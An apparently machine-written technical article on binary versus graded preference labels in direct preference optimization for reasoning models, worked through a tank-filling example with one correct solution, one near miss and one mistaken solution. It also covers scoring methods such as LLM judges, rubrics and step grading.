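# Binary and graded preference labels in direct preference optimization for reasoning

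## Direct preference optimization and its chosen and rejected labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. DPO pursues the same objective with a single loss on the pairs and no separate reward model. In its original form, the language model also generates no new answers during training.

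Preference data are collections of such pairs. Usually, a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. This method is appealing largely because picking the better answer is often easier than writing a good one. A program can also do the picking. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. Their other tests were on summarization and dialogue, where it is natural to ask which answer is better and there is seldom a right answer to check against.

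A preference pair has a binary label that shows which answer is better but not by how much. A graded label also records the size of the difference, as a number or an ordered category. The distinction matters somewhat for reasoning problems because two wrong solutions can be wrong to very different degrees.

### Three solutions to one problem

For example, a pump adds 12 litres a minute to an empty 240-litre tank, and a leak drains 2 litres a minute. How many minutes does the tank take to fill? A model writes three solutions to this school problem.

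| Solution | Working | Answer (minutes) | Score (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 − 2 = 10, then 240/10 = 24 | 24 | 0.9 |
| B | 12 − 2 = 10, then 240/10 = 26 | 26 | 0.5 |
| C | 12 + 2 = 14, then 240/14 ≈ 17.1 | 17.1 | 0.2 |

Solution A is correct. Solution B is nearly correct, with a sound method and one division error. Solution C has correct arithmetic but mistakenly treats the leak as a second pump.

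The score U is a number from 0 to 1 for the quality of one solution. The values for B and C come from *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (CU-DPO; Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026), which gives about 0.5 to correct reasoning with a minor arithmetic error and about 0.2 to a fundamentally flawed chain. The 0.9 for A is illustrative. It is below 1 because the paper's score, which comes from an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade answers), also counts efficiency and coherence. The score gap ΔU is the chosen solution's score minus the rejected one's, here 0.4 for A over B and 0.7 for A over C, and standard DPO uses neither the scores nor the gap.

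### From a comparison to a loss

DPO needs a rule that connects the quality of two answers with the outcome of a comparison between them. It borrows one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and assumes that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

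where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward counts. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Nobody observes these rewards. RLHF estimates them with the reward model; Rafailov and colleagues found a way to write them in terms of the language model itself. They started from the quantity that RLHF maximizes, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, and a setting called β fixes the size of the penalty. For any reward, this problem has a known best solution:

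π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the answer, and π* is the probability under the ideal trained model. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives

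r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the troublesome last term depends on the prompt alone. Two answers to the same prompt share it, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs.

What is left, with the model in training put in place of the ideal one, is the implicit reward: β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of an answer. The reward gap h is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. The DPO loss for one pair is then

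loss = −log σ(h),

the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the recorded outcome. Training minimizes its average over all pairs.

Suppose the reference model gives solution A a log-probability of −40 and solution B one of −38, so it slightly favours B, the solution with the slip. After some training, the values are −37 and −45. With β = 0.1, A's implicit reward is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and B's is 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7, so the reward gap is 1.0 and the loss is 0.31. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it would be the same if the values had moved to −42 and −50, which also give a gap of 1.0, even though the correct solution would then be less probable than at the start.

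### What each pair contributes

The gradient, which fixes the direction and size of each update, is

∇loss = −β · σ(−h) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)].

A training step goes against the gradient, so the bracket raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−h) weights the pair. It equals the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong outcome, so pairs that the model orders wrongly get more weight. The weight is 0.88 at h = −2 and 0.12 at h = 2. As h grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the push weakens without stopping at any target value of h. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler objective without this weighting, and on summarization it produced strings of repeated words.

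When training begins, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero, h = 0, and every pair has weight 0.5. The pair of A over B and the pair of A over C therefore have the same weight at the first step, though they push down different text. The weights diverge later, but they depend on the model's own probabilities and not on the scores 0.5 and 0.2, which do not appear in the formula.

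Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, identify a gap in DPO, which uses the order of two answers but ignores how much better one is. In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can represent the size of the difference. If 100 people compared the same two answers and 73 preferred the first, the estimated reward difference would be about 1. However, a typical dataset has only one verdict per pair, which is not enough to determine whether the preferred answer is slightly or much better.

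### The reference model and β

DPO measures change relative to a reference model. An answer has a positive implicit reward when the trained model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, even if that probability is still low. Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, ideally the same model that generated the answers. When that model is unavailable, they first train a substitute on the chosen answers.

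β fixes how large a change in log-probability counts as one unit of implicit reward. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 requires the log-probabilities of the two answers to move apart by 10. At β = 0.5 they need to move apart by only 2. A small β thus lets the model travel further from the reference before the weight σ(−h) fades, and a large β holds it closer. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

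Values of β are comparable only between losses that measure log-probability in the same way. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) set β to 25 in one DPO stage and 0.1 in another. The stage with β = 25 uses a length-normalized loss, which divides an answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). If both answers are 250 tokens long, a β of 25 in this loss is equivalent to the usual 0.1 without normalization.

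### How reasoning solutions get their labels

When a problem has a known answer, developers usually label solutions by checking them against it rather than asking people to compare them. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with about 7,500 training items. They sampled 30 solutions per problem from the model and compared each final answer with the answer key, scoring an exact match 1 and anything else 0. They then drew ten pairs per problem, each with a right solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. If the model had produced no right solution, they could use the human-written one; if it had produced no wrong one, they dropped the problem. Each round gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, which they used to train the model before sampling new solutions from it for the next round.

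Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. These gains depended on an extra loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%, and the chosen solutions became less probable during training, much as in the second set of invented numbers above.

This procedure does not check the reasoning steps. In the tank problem, it accepts A and rejects B and C, so it can build the pairs A over B and A over C. It cannot build B over C, because it rejects both.

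The word "rejected" can refer to two different binary labels. An accept-or-reject label is assigned to a single solution without comparing it to others. In DPO, "chosen" and "rejected" mean only that one solution in a pair is better than the other. A correct solution can therefore be rejected if its partner is also correct and more clearly argued, and B would be chosen if paired with C. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model for text, images, video and sound, describes a training stage that uses both kinds of label. The developers sampled answers to visual problems and marked each as accepted or rejected based on its outcome. They then applied the DPO loss to pairs of answers and a second loss, Binary Classifier Optimization, to individual accepted and rejected answers.

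Preference labels do not have to come from checking whether answers are correct. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Team Olmo took every chosen solution from a model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a much weaker related model with 0.6 billion. They did not filter the rejected solutions, so some are probably correct. Graded scores are also sometimes reduced to binary labels before training. For one stage, Xu and colleagues had an LLM judge rate answers from one to five on four qualities and averaged the ratings. They then labeled the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and the lowest as rejected, so the loss used only the order of the two answers, not their scores.

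### Where DPO stands in current training

Much training for reasoning now relies on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each result, and the update favours the attempts that pass. Where such checks exist, developers can do without preference pairs. Mellum2's developers chose this route because every training prompt had an unambiguous check (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026), and the reinforcement learning phase in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has no DPO stage. Other developers still use DPO before or after this kind of training. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's developers apply it last to improve their reasoning models' conversation, using an online form in which the model writes new answers for comparison as it trains. Xu and colleagues also place DPO after reinforcement learning, to improve qualities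 such as helpfulness and honesty, though mathematics scores also rose, by 4.1 points for their smaller model and 4.8 for the larger. Team Olmo uses DPO before reinforcement learning to improve reasoning itself, while noting that most recent efforts to build reasoning models skip preference training. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, 71.9 when reinforcement learning followed directly, and 74.1 with DPO in between. Those are single runs, so the 2.2-point advantage is suggestive at best. Research groups also still apply DPO directly to checkable reasoning. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a study of formal reasoning, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning mainly on reliability and hardly widened the range of problems solved. Binary labels are also becoming less common within DPO. Both Ministral 3 and the model in the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical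 Report* (2026) train instead on a reward model's estimated probability that an answer wins.

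## What the shared reject label discards

For the tank problem, an answer key yields only two pairs, A over B and A over C. B has a division slip, and C uses a mistaken method. These pairs omit three things that a careful marker would notice.

The shared reject label discards the comparison of B with C. The loss has no term for it, so whether the trained model ends up favouring B or C depends on where the reference model started and on side effects of training on the other two pairs. The sizes of the differences are missing too. Both pairs have the same target, that the chosen solution wins with probability 1, although the score gap is 0.4 in one and 0.7 in the other. The data also doesn't indicate how much an error on this problem matters compared with an error on another. A pair that prefers a tidy proof to a slightly longer one counts as one win, the same as A over C.

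More preference pairs can recover the first kind of lost information. Recovering the second requires some measure of size, and recovering the third requires a measure that is comparable across prompts.

### Adding the missing pair

A developer can add the pair B over C if something other than the answer key ranks the two. The three pairs then fix the order A, B, C, but not the spacing. Suppose the three implicit rewards start at zero and can move independently. The pair A over B lowers B's reward as much as B over C raises it, so B stays at zero, halfway between A and C, while A rises and C falls by equal amounts. B would end there whether its score were 0.85, barely worse than A's, or 0.25, barely better than C's, because the three labels would be the same. In a real language model, the solutions share wording and their probabilities move together, which disturbs the symmetry but adds no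 information about the scores.

Sampling more solutions gives a finer ranking. But the number of ranks between two solutions depends on which other solutions the model produced, so it is a poor measure of the difference in quality.

### Recovering the size from repeated votes

Mohsin and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model directly to the scores, so the probability of a win is σ(ΔU). On that assumption, A beats B with probability σ(0.4) = 0.599 and C with probability σ(0.7) = 0.668. Taking the log-odds of these two rates recovers the score differences, 0.4 and 0.7.

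Estimating the rates takes many votes, however. A win rate p estimated from n votes has variance p(1 − p)/n, so with n votes on each pair the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of

√[(0.599 × 0.401 + 0.668 × 0.332)/n] = √(0.462/n).

The true rates differ by 0.0695. For that difference to equal two standard errors,

n = 4 × 0.462 / 0.0695² ≈ 380.

Separating the two win rates by two standard errors takes about 380 votes on each pair, or 760 for one school problem. Even then, a real sample would show a difference that large only about half the time. Showing it four times in five would take roughly 750 votes per pair. At 380 votes each, the 55,000 pairs that Pang and colleagues drew in one round would need 21 million votes. The number of votes depends on how score is converted to reward. If one unit of score counted as five units of reward, the win rates would be 0.881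 and 0.971, and about 66 votes per pair would be enough, still far more than the usual one.

The calculation also assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model with the scores as rewards, which can easily be false. Voters in a hurry might check only the arithmetic on each line. They would notice that 240/10 is not 26 and reliably prefer A to B. But every line of C is correct arithmetic, so they would often miss what is wrong with it. A would then beat B more often than it beats C, so the gap estimated from the votes would be smaller for C, even though C is the worse solution.

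### When every vote agrees

An answer key returns the same verdict however often a developer consults it, and so does an LLM judge that always answers the same way. There are then no frequencies from which to recover a size. If a share p of the votes on a pair favours the chosen answer, the average DPO loss at reward gap h is

L(h) = −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h),

and its slope is σ(h) − p. At p = 0.599 the slope is zero at h = 0.4, where the dissenting votes stop the gap from growing. At p = 1 the slope is negative at every h. The loss then pushes both gaps, A over B and A over C, up without limit.

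*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer always beats another, the best policy under the DPO objective gives the loser a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Changing β, the strength of that penalty, only rescales the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, which is infinite at the optimum. The same can happen when people disagree but few votes are collected, because those votes may all agree by chance. With a true win rate of 0.8, three votes all favour the better answer 51% of the time, and a single vote is always unanimous.

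Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because its separate reward model tends to underfit. This keeps the rewards finite, so the penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model. Stopping training early keeps its reward gaps finite, but their sizes then depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and how easily the model can separate the two texts, none of which is the difference between the texts' scores. The same researchers propose a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which moves each pair's gap towards a fixed value. This prevents the gaps from growing without limit but doesn't recover how strongly one text was preferred to another, since A over B and A over C still have the same target.

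Mohsin and colleagues prove that DPO drives the implicit reward to equal the score U, up to a constant for each problem, assuming that labels occur with frequency σ(ΔU). But their pairs always mark the higher-scoring solution as chosen, so the frequency is 1 and the result does not apply to the standard loss on those pairs. The linear relation they find between reward and score after training therefore needs another explanation.

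### Comparing errors across prompts

Unanimous votes can also hide how much an error matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two improvements to an answer. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Mathematics with a known answer is an extreme case, because any competent marker prefers A to B and A to C every time. Vote frequencies measure how far people agree, so here they can't distinguish small errors from large ones.

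Whitfill and Slocum formalized the argument as an impossibility theorem. It covers training algorithms that must choose one model from a set of feasible ones, using only comparisons that record which of two answers to a prompt is better. No such algorithm chooses the developer's most preferred model for every feasible set and every possible preference, however large the dataset.

Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose that on the tank problem the first model writes A and the second writes C. On another problem, the second model writes a correct solution and the first writes a near miss, which is a solution like B with a sound method but a wrong final answer caused by a local slip. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the second prompt and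 prefers the second model. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model. The scores would give the algorithm some basis for choosing, since the first model's solutions total 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the second's total 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1.

This is a worst-case result, and it applies only when training has to trade performance on one prompt against performance on another. If some feasible model were best on every prompt, the order of the answers would be enough to find it. Such trade-offs do seem to occur. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, 27% of validation prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. The theorem does not contradict the vote calculation, because it assumes that each comparison has one fixed outcome, which leaves no noise from which to infer the size of a preference.

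For reasoning, the value of grades depends largely on the developer's goal. If the only goal is pass@1, the share of problems answered correctly on a single attempt, then B and C both have no value, and the two models in the example tie at one problem out of two. The accept-or-reject label already captures everything this developer values, so the theorem gives them no reason to collect grades. The case for grades then depends on a separate claim, that a model learns to answer more problems correctly when its training distinguishes B from C, which only experiments can settle.

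A developer who cares how severe errors are needs a scale on which a gap of 0.4 is worth the same on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum argue that ordinary rating scales lack this property, since a rating of five is not five times as good as a rating of one. They instead asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. The same objection applies to an LLM judge's scores from 0 to 1.

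### Finer labels when annotators disagree

Finer labels have a proven advantage for comparisons on which people disagree, which Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) study in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They note that the Llama 3 team at Meta had annotators choose among four strengths of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues instead turn each option into a number from 0 to 1 and use it as the training target. For example, annotators could choose "slightly better" (0.75) when they think 75% of people would prefer the first answer.

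The theory assumes only that the labels for each pair average to the share of the population that prefers the first answer. The usual loss is linear in the label, so coarse and fine labels have the same expected loss and, with unlimited data, would lead to the same model. With limited data, fine labels do better because they are less noisy. If 59.9% of people prefer A to B, a binary label is 1 for about three annotators in five and 0 for the others, with a variance of 0.24. If labels can also be 0.5, for "about the same", a mixture of 0.5 and 1 can give the same average with a variance of only 0.04, and a label of exactly 0.599 has no variance.

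Liu and colleagues analyze the benefit of finer labels using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They prove that a finer label never has a higher complexity than the binary one, for reward models and for DPO. A tighter bound does not guarantee a better model, so they also trained two small reward models on labels simulated from a much larger one. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, a test set from outside the training distribution.

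| Label | Llama 3.2, 1B (%) | Gemma 2, 2B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Adding a single middle option produces most of the gain, as the variances would suggest. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the four labels differ by at most half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

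The simulation satisfied the key assumption by design, because the large model's probabilities generated every label. Labels from real annotators may not satisfy it. Graded labels have a more basic limit when an answer key decides which answer wins. If A is certain to beat B, the labels must average 1, and since no label can exceed 1, every label must be 1. The graded label is then identical to the binary label and has no advantage over it. Liu and colleagues grade how likely an answer is to win, whereas the score U grades how good a solution is, and these differ on checkable problems.

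### The claimed saving in labels

Mohsin and colleagues argue for scores on different grounds. They prove that, for K solutions per problem, scoring needs fewer labels than comparing by a factor of order K log K, which they put at about 24 for K = 8.

Scoring K solutions takes K labels, one for each. For comparisons, the assumption is that pairs are drawn at random, with repeats, until every possible pair has appeared at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, and it takes on the order of K² log K draws. Dividing by the K labels needed for scoring gives the stated factor.

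Drawing pairs at random is an inefficient way to rank solutions. Eight solutions form 28 pairs, and drawing every pair at least once takes about 110 draws on average. The order is known once all seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking have been drawn, which takes an average of about 73. A developer could instead list every pair once. A sorting procedure that chooses each comparison based on earlier results needs at most 16 comparisons.

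| Way of ranking eight solutions | Labels | Relative to scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs until all 28 have appeared | about 110 | 13.7 |
| Random pairs until the order is settled | about 73 | 9.1 |
| Every pair once | 28 | 3.5 |
| Sorting | at most 16 | 2 |
| Scoring each solution | 8 | 1 |

Mohsin and colleagues concede in an appendix that sorting needs only about K log K comparisons, which reduces the saving to a factor of log K. They reply that annotators and LLM judges usually label pairs in batches, whereas sorting has to wait for each result, and that noisy or inconsistent verdicts would disrupt sorting. This is reasonable, but a batch can contain every pair exactly once, so batching does not justify the factor of 24. Scoring does require less reading, because a judge reads one solution to score it and two to compare them. Sixteen comparisons therefore take 32 readings, compared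 with eight for scoring.

The theorem also treats scores as exact. Mohsin and colleagues get theirs from an LLM judge, and these scores correlate at 0.85 with independent measures of quality, which is good but leaves room for error. If each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge would misorder B and C about 2% of the time, and two solutions only 0.1 apart about 24% of the time. Mohsin and colleagues deliberately train on some pairs less than 0.15 apart, where such mistakes would be common. Averaging repeated scores would reduce these mistakes but require more labels.

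Both label counts also contain a term d/ε² for learning a reward function that works on new problems, where d measures the model's capacity and ε is the tolerated error. The counts differ by a factor of K log K only when this term is small compared with N K² log K, where N is the number of problems and K is the number of solutions per problem. The paper's experiments used 450 problems with eight solutions each, which makes N K² log K about 86,000. But a neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, and the trained models had billions, so the shared term would probably be large enough to make the difference between the counts negligible.

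The theorem concerns the number of labels needed to recover an order. It does not account for the value of knowing the size of each gap, which only scores provide. Their dataset does not test the theorem either. They trained on 5,830 of 12,600 possible pairs, and much of that reduction comes from comparing the best solution to each problem with the other seven and skipping comparisons among the rest.

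### How many wrong solutions are near misses

Distinguishing B from C is worthwhile only if solutions like B are reasonably common. Wei and colleagues (2022) made an early count in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reading 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B, a Google model. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20 solutions and left out one step in 18, while the other seven had different faults. *Masked Thought* (2024), a paper on training for mathematical reasoning, adopts Wei and colleagues' distinction between minor errors, which one correction would fix, and major ones. Calculation slips and single missing steps are minor, while misunderstandings and incoherent steps are major. By that definition, about 40% of the PaLM errors were minor.

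Later counts of error types vary widely with the problems tested. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, Zhang and Graf (2025) labelled each step of four models' solutions to tasks they had designed to provoke mistakes. Procedural slips, such as faulty arithmetic or a miscopied number, outnumbered conceptual errors. But one of the three tasks was multiplying two five-digit numbers, which leaves little room for a conceptual error. GPT-4o got this task right in two of 30 attempts. On similarly basic tasks, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) attributes 47% of reasoning models' errors to computation.

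The share of near misses is lower on harder problems. Golladay and Bani Yaghoub (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems*, gave three models 30 problems from a Missouri college contest. Of the 40 wrong answers, two came from otherwise correct reasoning. That 5% probably underestimates near misses, because they count computational errors as incorrect reasoning, and these made up 5% to 30% of each model's errors. The sample is also small, with only five wrong answers from the best model.

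Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) made the largest and most recent of these hand counts in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They classified 583 wrong answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to problems from MATH, a benchmark that runs from school to early university level. Some answers fell into more than one class.

| Type of error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty logic or misuse of a theorem | 230 |
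| Misunderstood problem | 185 |
| Arithmetic or algebra | 135 |
| Right result, wrongly copied as the final answer | 37 |
| Wrong formula or confused concept | 32 |
| No real error | 15 |

If arithmetic, algebra and copying errors count as local slips, there are 172 cases, or at most 30% of the wrong answers. The share of near misses is lower because some of these solutions also contain a logical error. But in 38 of the 230 logical errors, the model derived the candidate answers and then picked the wrong one, and a lenient marker might also count those as near misses. In the last row, the benchmark's answer was wrong or the model's answer was acceptable, so the reject label was a mistake.

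On MATH, then, roughly a fifth to a third of wrong answers are near misses, enough to matter when grading against an answer key gives every wrong answer the same reject label. These counts mostly cover models released by early 2025, and stronger models may well make a different mix of errors.

It is also hard to tell a misunderstood problem from a missing step. In one problem Yoshida and colleagues describe, a friend has at least 200 eggs, and one egg is left over whether they go into boxes of 12 or boxes of 13. The model correctly found that the number must be one more than a multiple of 156, but answered 157. Adding another 156 gives the right answer, 313. Yoshida and colleagues class this as a misunderstood problem because the model ignored the 200-egg minimum, but by the standard of *Masked Thought* a marker could equally call it a missing step.

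## Giving a partly correct solution a score

To use near misses, a developer needs a method that scores solution B above solution C. At least five kinds of method exist, but they don't all rank the two the same way.

| Method | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with a rubric | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Three fixed levels | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of steps that follow from earlier ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of steps before the first error | 0.5 | 0 |
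| Share of sampled continuations that reach 24 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed, for a program | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last two rows rest on invented results, and a different set of tests could reverse the last one.

### An LLM judge with a rubric

A rubric is a list of qualities to grade. The judge in CU-DPO, a small model called Qwen 2.5 7B, grades each solution from 0 to 1 on correctness, efficiency and coherence, and also chooses a weight for each quality. The score is

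U = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃)/3,

where the s are the grades and the w are the weights. Because of the division by three, a perfect solution scores 1 only if the weights add up to 3. Mohsin and colleagues let the judge choose the weights so that the balance can suit each problem, and report that it consistently gives correctness the most weight.

The invented grades below, with weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, reproduce the scores of B and C.

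| Solution | Correctness | Efficiency | Coherence | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, graded on its surface | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the judge marks C's answer wrong but still rates the argument as short and coherent. This mistake is easy to make because C's second line does follow from its first, and it cuts the gap between B and C from 0.3 to 0.1. If the judge chose weights of 2.1, 0.45 and 0.45, B's score would fall to 0.38 with the same grades. If the judge uses different weights for two solutions to the same problem, part of the gap between their scores comes from the weights.

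Putting all the weight on correctness would bring back the binary label, as Mohsin and colleagues argue, but only if the correctness grade is all or nothing. It is in their version for causal reasoning, where an answer key determines the grade. Two wrong answers then both get 0 for correctness, and any difference between their scores comes from the other two grades.

The judge's correlation of 0.85 with independent measures of quality combines two results from 3,600 solutions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.867 with whether the answer was right on two sets of computational problems, and 0.821 with an expert's rating from 1 to 5 on a set of proofs. The correlation with length was only 0.23, so the judge was not simply giving longer solutions higher scores. Four other small models scored 400 of the solutions, and their rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.80 with the judge's, so a typical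 pair of judges ordered roughly one in ten pairs of solutions differently.

These results are good, but they mainly show whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. If each computational solution counts as either right or wrong, a correlation of 0.867 means that this distinction accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores (0.867² = 0.75). The other 25% includes the difference between B and C, random variation and everything else. The expert ratings do measure degrees of quality, but the correlation pools good and bad proofs, so it could be high even if the judge ordered the bad ones poorly. The judge also made mistakes about correctness. On one of the computational sets, the approach it scored highest for each problem gave a right answer 68.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the others. Some of the wrong choices may have been on problems where no solution was right.

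### A few fixed levels

A scale with few levels is easier for a judge to apply. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its rubric gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. On this scale C gets 0. B most naturally gets 0.5, but the rubric also requires a proof that the stated answer is valid, and no valid proof exists that the tank takes 26 minutes to fill, so a strict marker could give B 0 as well. A developer who uses a proof rubric for problems with numerical answers should therefore specify how a wrong final answer affects the score.

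A finer scale has the same difficulty. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 7, with 5 or 6 for largely correct proofs with minor issues and 3 or 4 for partial progress with significant logical errors. Only 6 and 7 count as correct, so a largely correct proof with minor issues is labeled correct if it scores 6 but incorrect if it scores 5.

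Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade proofs on the three-level scale, then trained a model, called a verifier, to match their grades. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and the expert's. This rule encourages a middle grade when the verifier is uncertain. If 0 and 1 each have a 40% chance of being the expert's grade and 0.5 has a 20% chance, answering 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while answering 0 or 1 earns 0.5. So a grade of 0.5 can mean that the proof has a minor error, or that the verifier is uncertain whether it has a serious one.

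Shao and colleagues point out that the rule also gives a verifier full reward when it grades a flawed proof correctly but reports errors that don't exist. They trained a second model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the grade, and included its score in the reward. The second model's average rating of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same.

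Levels help only if the judge notices the error. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 proofs that experts had already marked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting was better balanced. It accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones, though only 55% when it also had to give the right reason. These are hard cases, because the benchmark leaves out proofs that an earlier judge found easy to assess, and newer models may do better. But a judge that tends to accept plausible but flawed arguments will overrate C more often than B, whose slip anyone can find by redoing the division.

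### Counting correct steps

A developer can also split a solution into steps, grade each one and combine the grades. *DEDUCE* (Pandey, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) defines a simple version of this score as the number of correctly inferred steps divided by the total number of steps. In the paper's example, a three-step proof with a false second step scores 0.67, even though its conclusion depends on that step.

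B and C have two steps each. B's subtraction is right and its division is wrong, so it scores 0.5. C's first step is wrong, but its second correctly divides 240 by 14. If a step counts as correct whenever it follows from earlier ones, C also scores 0.5, the same as B. If every step that relies on an error counts as wrong, C scores 0, but then a long solution with a slip in its first line would get no credit for the sound work after it.

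Another option is to score the share of steps before the first error, which gives B 0.5 and C 0. This ranks them correctly, but only because C goes wrong early. A ten-step solution that miscopies a number in step 2 but reasons soundly from there would score 0.1, while one that is flawless until it assumes its conclusion in step 9 would score 0.8, even though the first is closer to correct. Kong and colleagues found that proofs written by models often contain minor slips before the error that invalidates them, so their experts read each proof to the end and marked fatal errors separately from recoverable ones. A score based on the first fatal error would rank the two ten-step solutions correctly.

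Step grades usually come from a model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the rule for combining these probabilities can give different solutions nearly the same score. A common rule takes the lowest probability. If B's steps get 0.95 and 0.05 and C's get 0.1 and 0.9, B scores 0.05 and C scores 0.1, so both are near zero, much as under the shared reject label. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports better results from averaging the steps on a log-odds scale. Converted back to a probability, that average is 0.5 for both B and C. The paper's aim was to pick the best of several sampled solutions, and a rule that does this well can still be useless for ranking wrong ones.

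The same paper has more helpful evidence on how to obtain the step grades. It used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 model-written solutions in which people had marked the first error. When a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution in one pass, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.5. Judging every step separately raised it to 78.6, and a majority vote over eight judgments of each step raised it to 82.8. A majority vote over eight judgments of each whole solution reached only 77.8, so judging steps separately improved the score beyond what repetition alone achieved.

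### Continuations and tests

Math-Shepherd grades steps without human markers, using an answer key instead of a judge. It stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. Mohsin and colleagues used it with at least eight continuations per step to produce yes-or-no labels for a comparison with step-level training. A developer could also use the share of correct continuations as a grade.

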